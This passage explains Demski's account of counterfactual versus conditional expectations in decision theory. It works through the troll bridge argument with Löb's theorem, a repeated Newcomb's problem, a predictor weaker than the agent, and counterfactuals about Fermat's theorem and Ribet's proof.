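Demski also suspects that the permissive theory prevents an agent from learning. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box and $10 or nothing in the closed one. Traders who believe in physical causes hold that taking both boxes always yields $1 more than taking one. Their rivals hold that one box yields $10 and two boxes yield $1. If the agent takes one box and gets $10, as both groups predicted, the first group concludes that two boxes would have yielded $11. The agent never observes what two boxes would have yielded, so this belief can persist, and rivals who bet on $1 lose their money. If the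 bets had been conditional on taking two boxes, the market would have refunded them. Demski lists this suspicion among the claims that still need checking.

He therefore wants counterfactual expectations to approach conditional ones wherever the agent gets good feedback, without defining one in terms of the other. This would block step 2 of the argument about the bridge. Even if we suppose that the logic proves crossing leads to −10, the agent's counterfactual expectation for crossing could still be 10, and it could cross for that reason. The troll would then leave the bridge alone, so step 4 fails and Löb's theorem does not apply. Without the proof, the conditional expectation can also be 10, so the two expectations would differ only under a supposition that is never true.

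A troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who does not decide by conditional expectations. Those who do decide that way never cross, so nobody would have a good way to cross, and not crossing would no longer look like a mistake.

He admits he has not constructed a theory that does all this. One option is to find further rules for counterfactual beliefs. Another is a new kind of conditional bet whose price can stay the same even after someone proves that the condition implies a certain outcome. He calls this a radical departure from the usual formula for conditional probability.

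It is also a problem for case 1. Ribet proved that if Fermat's theorem fails, a non-modular curve exists, and that proof is the only reason to accept the conditional. If a reasoner may disregard a proof from antecedent to consequent when forming a counterfactual belief, it may disregard Ribet's. For actions, experience could show which proofs to disregard, since an agent that crosses the bridge safely has evidence against the explosion. Experience could not show whether to disregard Ribet's proof, because nobody can observe what would follow if Fermat's theorem were false.

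### Judging counterfactuals by their results

Demski treats a way of evaluating counterfactuals as good if agents that use it decide well. One participant goes further and suggests solving the decision problems directly, because it is at least clear what counts as winning. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can simulate the predictor to learn what is in the closed box before choosing. It is then tempted to take both boxes, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the closed box empty. An agent that could be relied on to take only the closed box would get the million dollars.

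One can therefore look for a design that gets the million without first settling what would have happened otherwise. The same participant notes that such a design, if it used proof length, would need a short proof that if the agent takes one box, the predictor expects it to. This requires the agent to reason in a way that the weaker predictor can follow, which not every powerful agent does.

The practical test has a drawback even for decisions, because judging a method by its results requires knowing which results the agent could have got, and people can disagree about that. Staying off the bridge looks like a mistake only because we believe the agent could have crossed safely. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists deny that the agent who takes one box has chosen well, although that agent ends up richer.

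The Fermat conditionals have no payoffs of this kind. A bet on 2+2=5 that is conditional on Fermat's theorem being false is always refunded. A bet on what would have been the case needs a judge who already knows the right verdict.

Case 1 mattered to a practical decision in the 1980s, because it gave number theorists who wanted to settle Fermat's theorem a good reason to work on modularity. But the material conditional that Ribet proved, "if Fermat's theorem is false, some elliptic curve is not modular", gave them the same reason, so the success of that research does not show that the counterfactual was also true. Wiles has since finished the proof, so number theorists no longer face that decision.
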